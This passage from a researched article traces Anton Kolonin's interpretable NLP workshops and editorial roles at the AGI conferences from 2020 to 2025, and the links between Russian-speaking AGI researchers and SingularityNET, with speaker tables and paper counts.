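Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy, a critic of the organisers' approach, was scheduled to speak for half an hour, directly after Vepstas and before Kolonin. He was one of the organisers the next year.

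In his 2022 talk, Kolonin turned to a more basic problem, discovering words and punctuation without supervision, which a program needs to do before it can learn how words link. In 2023 he spoke about a program that tunes its own settings to split text into words, and words into meaningful parts, across languages. This work could help fill a gap in the 2018 grammar learner, which ignored word endings.

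The 2023 workshop took place in Stockholm and online on the afternoon of 19 June. By then most of the speakers had turned to neural language models, and of the five talks that Aigents lists, only Kolonin's does not refer to them in its title. Patrick Hammer and Peter Isaev were to demonstrate NARS-GPT, which combines the NARS reasoning program with a GPT model. Zachar Ponimash and Victor Nosko were to present a software library for explaining the output of generative transformers. Goertzel and three colleagues had a talk on connecting large language models to formal logic through diagrams of a sentence's meaning. Mikhaylovskiy's talk was about patterns that appear at several scales in languages and in language models.

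The organisers used the same introduction to the workshop every year from 2021 to 2024. In it they promised talks on Link Grammar and complained about hard-coded rules, but no title in 2023 or 2024 mentions Link Grammar.

In 2024 Kolonin was the only host. The AGI Society's *Schedule* for AGI-24 in Seattle lists the session as a tutorial lasting two and a half hours on 13 August, compared with six and a half hours, including lunch, in 2021. Kolonin was to review the field and its applications. Ivan Bondarenko's talk was on transferring knowledge of a subject into a neural network. Nosko's was on a detector of hallucinations, or false statements, for language models that look up documents before they answer. Anna Arinicheva's was on diagnosing distorted thinking from what people write, an approach that Kolonin had already applied to posts about bitcoin.

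The table combines the four workshop programmes with affiliations from the organisers' pages, the AGI-22 committee list and the AGI-22 finance workshop. Goertzel, Suarez-Madrigal, Leung and Belayneh shared one talk, and it is unclear which of them spoke.

| Speaker | Affiliation | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Kolonin | Novosibirsk State University, Aigents, SingularityNET | 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024 |
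| Victor Nosko | not given | 2022, 2023, 2024 |
| Linas Vepstas | OpenCog Foundation | 2021, 2022 |
| Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy | NTR Labs | 2022, 2023 |
| Vignav Ramesh | SingularityNET, Aigents | 2021 |
| Robert Freeman | not given | 2021 |
| Mukul Vishwas | SingularityDAO | 2022 |
| Patrick Hammer | Stockholm University | 2023 |
| Peter Isaev | Temple University | 2023 |
| Zachar Ponimash | not given | 2023 |
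| Ben Goertzel | SingularityNET, OpenCog Foundation | 2023 |
| Andres Suarez-Madrigal | not given | 2023 |
| Man Hin Leung | not given | 2023 |
| Amen Belayneh | not given | 2023 |
| Ivan Bondarenko | not given | 2024 |
| Anna Arinicheva | not given | 2024 |

These documents list a Russian institution for only two of the 16 speakers, Kolonin and Mikhaylovskiy, who is listed as head of the Russian software company NTR Labs. The actual number may be higher, because the documents give no affiliation for half of the speakers. The lists of organisers are more complete. One of the two organisers in 2021 had a post at a Russian institution, as did two of the four in 2022 and three of the five in 2023.

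### "AGI in FinTech"

Kolonin hosted a second workshop at AGI-22, "AGI in FinTech". It ran from 2 pm to 5 pm on 19 August in the room where he had hosted INLP that morning.

SingularityDAO's *AGI in FinTech (AGIFT) Workshop 2022* lists five speakers: Kolonin for SingularityNET, three people from SingularityDAO, and James Oswald of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Kolonin presented a portfolio management platform, Vishwas spoke on predicting prices from media and market data, and Alexey Glushchenko presented the market-making agent that he, Kolonin and others described in the AGI-22 proceedings. Chris Poulin explained how to build AI for finance from start to finish. Four of the five speakers came from two related organisations close to Kolonin, and the workshop was partly a showcase for their products.

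The workshop had some connection with Kolonin's research on general agents. Slides that SingularityDAO (2022) published from it describe a "Narrow AGI for Market Making Agent". The agent observes that the price is high, records that it then offered to sell, and infers a causal rule from such events. Its basic values are high returns and low losses. The slides cite Kolonin's 2021 paper on learning from experience and a chapter by Evgenii Vityaev on purpose in the brain. "Narrow AGI" probably refers to a general design that has only one job to do, though the phrase is a contradiction if AGI means broad ability.

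### Reviewing and editing

Kolonin served on the program committees of at least the 2021, 2022 and 2023 conferences. In 2021 the committee had 32 members and received 50 submissions. Each submission had 2.57 reviews on average, which works out to about four per member. The committee accepted 36 papers, or 72%, a higher share than at any other meeting with known figures. Kolonin was an author of three of them.

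One version of the AGI Society's committee page also lists Kolonin on the 2022 organising committee, with Pei Wang, Hammer, Isaev and four others. Another version lists only those four: Goertzel, Iklé, Alexey Potapov and Sergey Shalyapin. Kolonin, Hammer and Isaev were all running or speaking at workshops that year, and Wang created NARS, the subject of one of the workshops. Most likely, the Society added the workshop organisers to the list, and Kolonin's place on it reflected his two workshops rather than any wider responsibility for the conference.

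His most senior role came in 2025, when he edited the two volumes of the AGI-25 proceedings with Matthew Iklé and Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University. The editors have changed often; dblp's *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists Kristinn Thórisson, Isaev and Arash Sheikhlar for 2024, and a different three for 2023. Thórisson also chaired the 2024 conference, and the 2023 editors included organisers of the Stockholm meeting. Kolonin had no such local connection with Reykjavik, where AGI-25 took place, but he had years of reviewing experience and a long association with Iklé's colleagues at SingularityNET.

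The two volumes contain more about safety than Kolonin's own papers do. In dblp's contents lists, six of the 72 titles refer to safety, alignment or governance, including Craig Kaplan's *Designing Safe SuperIntelligence* and a paper by Zhaowei Zhang and colleagues on designing incentives for AI alignment and governance. Twelve titles refer to consciousness. The selection is not good evidence of Kolonin's own priorities, because he had two co-editors and editors can choose only from what authors submit.

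### 2025, 2026 and the AGI Society

There is no record of an INLP workshop in 2025 or 2026. One may have taken place, since the home pages for both meetings don't list individual workshops. The last INLP event confirmed in the programme is the 2024 tutorial.

The AGI Society's home page for AGI-25, *The 18th Annual AGI Conference*, does not list Kolonin among the keynote speakers. It does list Shavrina, his former co-organiser, who had moved to Meta by then. Kolonin is also not among the speakers on the AGI-26 home page or in the line-up that Invezz reported. The call for papers in the AGI Society's *AGI-26* refers to a technical conference committee without naming its members. He could have reviewed papers or had some other unpublicised role, but there is no evidence of a talk or a workshop.

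He has no known office in the AGI Society either.

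## Ties between Russian-speaking researchers and Goertzel's network

Kolonin belonged to a community of Russian-speaking AGI developers and, from at least 2018, to Goertzel's SingularityNET. He could introduce people in one group to people in the other, and so could be useful to the AGI Society without holding office in it. Alexey Potapov, another SingularityNET researcher, could also make such introductions. He was already editing conference proceedings with Goertzel in 2015, according to dblp, three years before Kolonin's first paper appeared in them.

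### The agirussia groups and seminars

The community uses the name "agirussia" for a Telegram group, a Facebook group and a Google Groups mailing list, "AGI in Russian". According to *AGI groups and workshops in Russian*, an announcement apparently from 2020, members discuss how to develop AGI, whether it is possible, and the ethical, legal, social and existential questions it raises.

That year the community began holding online seminars every Thursday at 6 pm Moscow time. Usually one person speaks for an hour or more, followed by about half an hour of discussion, though some sessions are round tables. According to an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, the seminars had run weekly for two years and included a 2020 round table on what an artificial system would need to be conscious.

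It is unclear who runs the groups. The seminars have no permanent chair, and the speaker or whoever proposes a session usually arranges the video link and the moderation. Kolonin moderated at least one, a joint session with the Russian bank Sberbank on 17 September 2020. In slides from the same year, Kolonin (2020) listed the Telegram and Facebook groups as places to stay in touch with him. He was evidently an active member, but neither fact shows that he founded or ran the community.

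Three of the five presenters at the Sberbank session had been on the programme of AGI-20, held online three months earlier, so they did not need Kolonin to introduce them to the conferences. Albert Efimov spoke about his "post-Turing methodology", the subject of his AGI-20 poster. Andrey Chertok and Tatiana Shavrina, who had both lectured at AGI-20, gave a talk with Dmitry Salikhov on measuring progress towards AGI. Sergey Markov led a discussion of an article about how to tell when AGI is close enough for a huge, concentrated effort, a "Manhattan Project", to achieve it.

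### Conference news on the mailing list

Goertzel's announcement of AGI-22 was posted to the mailing list, though it is unclear by whom. It was written in English and addressed to "Dear AGI enthusiast". He promised speakers equal time whether they came to St Petersburg or presented remotely. In another message to the list, Kolonin invited members to the first INLP workshop, in October 2021, which was free to attend online.

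The clearest example came just before AGI-24. On 11 August, Kolonin (2024) announced his 13 August INLP session to the list in *Приглашаем на воркшоп в рамках конференции AGI-2024* ("We invite you to a workshop at the AGI-2024 conference"). Most of the message is in English. The session began at 9 am in Seattle, 7 pm in Moscow and 11 pm in Novosibirsk.

Kolonin also advertised the conferences outside the Russian-speaking community, on the Link Grammar list. The agirussia posts show that members could have heard about them, but not how many attended as a result.

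### The two St Petersburg meetings

The AGI Society originally planned to hold its 2020 conference in St Petersburg on 23–26 June, according to *AGI-20*, the conference's submission page on EasyChair. The organisers had chosen a hotel on the Griboedov Canal and planned to use its Tolstoy Hall as the main stage. Because of Covid-19, they moved the June meeting online and added a day at the start. They tentatively postponed the in-person part to 16–19 September, according to the AGI Society's *Venue* page.

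There is no evidence that the September meeting took place. The description of the proceedings edited by Goertzel, Panov and colleagues places the conference in St Petersburg that month, but the publisher may have kept the planned dates. The agirussia seminar with Sberbank was held online on the evening of 17 September, which would have been the second day of the conference. The seminar involved several of the same people, which would have been odd if they were all meeting in St Petersburg.

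Russian-speaking researchers played a large part in the online meeting. Besides his keynote, Kolonin gave two tutorials, according to the AGI Society's schedule, one on building online environments for social AI agents with Aigents and another, with Evgenii Vityaev, on combining logic and probability. Valery Tarasov gave the first keynote of the main conference. Shavrina gave a 15-minute guest lecture on Russian SuperGLUE, a set of tests of how well language models understand Russian.

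The Society chose St Petersburg again for 2022. In February, Kolonin still expected to go there, and in *Interpretable Natural Language Processing (INLP) Workshop* (Kolonin, 2022) he called for talks at the conference venue, "depending on COVID-19 regulations". The conference took place instead at The Crocodile, a music venue in Seattle.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January | Kolonin writes that AGI-22 will be in St Petersburg and online on 21–24 June |
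| 20 February | Kolonin's call for workshop talks still gives St Petersburg |
| 24 February | Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| 30 April | Deadline for submitting papers |
| 27 July | The AGI Society creates a page on its website for the Seattle meeting |
| 19–22 August | AGI-22 takes place in Seattle and online |

The organisers are not known to have given a reason for the move, and it is unclear when they decided on it. The heading of EasyChair's *AGI-22* page gives Seattle and the August dates, while the text below still gives St Petersburg and June. The July web page is a call for papers created almost three months after the deadline, so the Society had probably already decided on the move and was rebuilding its website.

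The AGI Society's *AGI-22* advertised a free livestream, hosted by SingularityNET, of all four days of the Seattle meeting, so researchers could follow it without travelling.

### Other people who connected the two groups

Potapov had a stronger position in Goertzel's network than Kolonin did. He edited five volumes of the proceedings, all with Goertzel as a co-editor. By 2020 he was at the SingularityNET Foundation. At AGI-22 he and Goertzel hosted the OpenCog Hyperon workshop that clashed with INLP. Potapov's regular co-authors Vitaly Bogdanov and Anatoly Belikov had given a tutorial at AGI-20 on using OpenCog to combine neural and symbolic methods. His group seems to have worked on Goertzel's main software project, whereas Kolonin's project, Aigents, was separate.

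Aleksandr Panov, of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke at AGI-19 with Alexey Kovalev and co-edited the 2020 proceedings. He had at least one paper in every volume from 2020 to 2023, none of them with Goertzel or Kolonin, and there is no record of him holding a position at SingularityNET. His case suggests that a Russian research group could take part in the conferences regularly without working for Goertzel or writing papers with Kolonin.

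Denis Ponomaryov co-edited the 2022 volume but has no paper in any volume from 2020 to 2024. Goertzel, Iklé and Potapov edited the 2021 volume, for the meeting in Palo Alto. For both meetings planned for St Petersburg, the team included another Russian-speaking editor, first Panov and then Ponomaryov. The organisers may have wanted someone with local connections, but they did not choose Kolonin either time. He first became an editor for a meeting in Iceland.

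Shavrina worked more closely with Kolonin. She was at Sberbank when she lectured at AGI-20 and spoke at the seminar he moderated that September. She was one of the INLP organisers in 2022, according to Aigents, although the conference programme lists only Kolonin and Vepstas as hosts. She gave a keynote in 2025, when Kolonin co-edited the proceedings, but there is no evidence that he was involved in inviting her.

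| Person | Known SingularityNET post | Volumes edited | Papers in the 2020–2024 volumes | Other roles at the conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton Kolonin | yes | 2025 | 7 | talks, tutorials and workshops |
| Alexey Potapov | yes | 2015, 2017, 2020, 2021, 2022 | 4 | panel in 2020, Hyperon workshop in 2022 |
| Aleksandr Panov | no | 2020 | 5 | talk in 2019 |
| Denis Ponomaryov | no | 2022 | 0 | none known |
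| Tatiana Shavrina | no | none | 0 | lecture in 2020, INLP in 2022, keynote in 2025 |

### What passed through Kolonin

Kolonin and Potapov both worked at SingularityNET. Kolonin's job there made him part of Goertzel's network, but it isn't evidence that he brought anyone else in. Russian participation can also be hard to see, because the AGI Society sometimes listed Kolonin under SingularityNET without mentioning Novosibirsk.

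Shared papers are better evidence, since the authors must at least have worked on the same project. Kolonin and Goertzel wrote two conference papers together, in 2018 and 2019, both on learning a grammar from text, but none in the next five volumes. Oleg Baskov co-wrote both grammar papers. In 2023 someone of the same name, presumably the same person, wrote a paper on a hybrid design for AGI with Sergey Shumsky, another Russian-speaking researcher. It is unknown whether Kolonin had any part in that collaboration.

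Vityaev's connection to Kolonin is more direct. They gave the 2020 tutorial together, and Vityaev was first author of their 2022 paper on brain principles. He also had papers without Kolonin in the 2020 and 2021 volumes, so he did not depend on Kolonin to take part in the conferences.

Kolonin's INLP workshops provide the strongest evidence that he linked Russian-speaking researchers to Goertzel's network. Victor Nosko, Zachar Ponimash, Ivan Bondarenko and Anna Arinicheva all appeared on the workshop programmes, but none of them has a paper in the conference volumes from 2020 to 2024. The workshop is their only known route to the conferences in those years. Kolonin also advertised Nosko, Bondarenko and Arinicheva to the agirussia list in 2024. All four probably came from the Russian-speaking community, but this is an inference, because the programmes do not list their affiliations.

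Other people at the workshops had already taken part in an AGI conference and did not need Kolonin to introduce them. Shavrina had lectured at AGI-20 before she helped to organise INLP, and Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy had presented a poster there, on how to test the strength of an AI, two years before his first INLP talk. Kolonin gave them another reason to take part, which may have helped to keep them involved.

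On this evidence, Kolonin was one of several links between the two groups. He mattered most to people who gave workshop talks and had no paper in the proceedings. He may also have made private introductions that were never recorded, but so may Potapov and the others.

### Participation before and after 2022

The contents lists for the proceedings do not give affiliations, so the number of papers from Russian institutions cannot be counted from them. As a rough alternative, the table counts papers by six recurring authors from the Russian-speaking research community: Anton Kolonin, Panov, Potapov, Alexei Samsonovich, Shumsky and Vityaev. Each paper counts once, even if two of them wrote it. The figures come from dblp's lists for 2020 to 2022, its *16th AGI 2023* and its *17th AGI 2024*.

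| Volume | All papers | Papers by any of the six | Share | Of these, papers by Kolonin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38 | 6 | 16% | 0 |
| 2021 | 36 | 7 | 19% | 3 |
| 2022 | 44 | 8 | 18% | 3 |
| 2023 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 1 |
| 2024 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Kolonin is an author of only 7 of these 25 papers. His 2023 paper, on an agent that manages an investment portfolio, was his tenth in the conference volumes since 2018. Most of the other 18 have little to do with his research. In 2020 Potapov's group proposed problems from elementary school mathematics olympiads as a test for AGI. In the 2022 volume, Igor Pivovarov and Shumsky described a model of the human brain that learned to play an Atari game on a single processor. In 2023 Panov's group evaluated how well language models plan tasks for an agent with a body. Samsonovich's papers are mostly about emotion and social behaviour in artificial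 agents.

Participation by the six clearly fell after 2022, but the war is not the only possible explanation. The 2023 drop came entirely from the two with known SingularityNET posts, Potapov, who went from two papers to none, and Kolonin, who went from three to one. Panov, Samsonovich and Shumsky had one paper each in both 2022 and 2023. If Russian institutions had been withdrawing from the conferences, Panov's papers should have been among the first to disappear. The drop may have more to do with SingularityNET's smaller part in the 2023 meeting.

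That explanation does not work for 2024, when all six were missing from the volume. The volume was small, though, and they may have had unrelated reasons for not publishing in it. Choosing authors who were active in the earlier years also exaggerates the decline, because some of them would probably have moved on anyway. On the other hand, the count leaves out authors who appeared only once. Efimov and Mikhaylovskiy both had papers in the 2020 volume and none in the next four, so a full count might show a steeper decline.

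None of the six had a paper at AGI-24, but Kolonin hosted a workshop there with three other speakers on the programme. Samsonovich returned to the proceedings in 2025 with a paper, written with Tuan Minh Nguyen, on using neural networks to detect people's intentions in dialogue.
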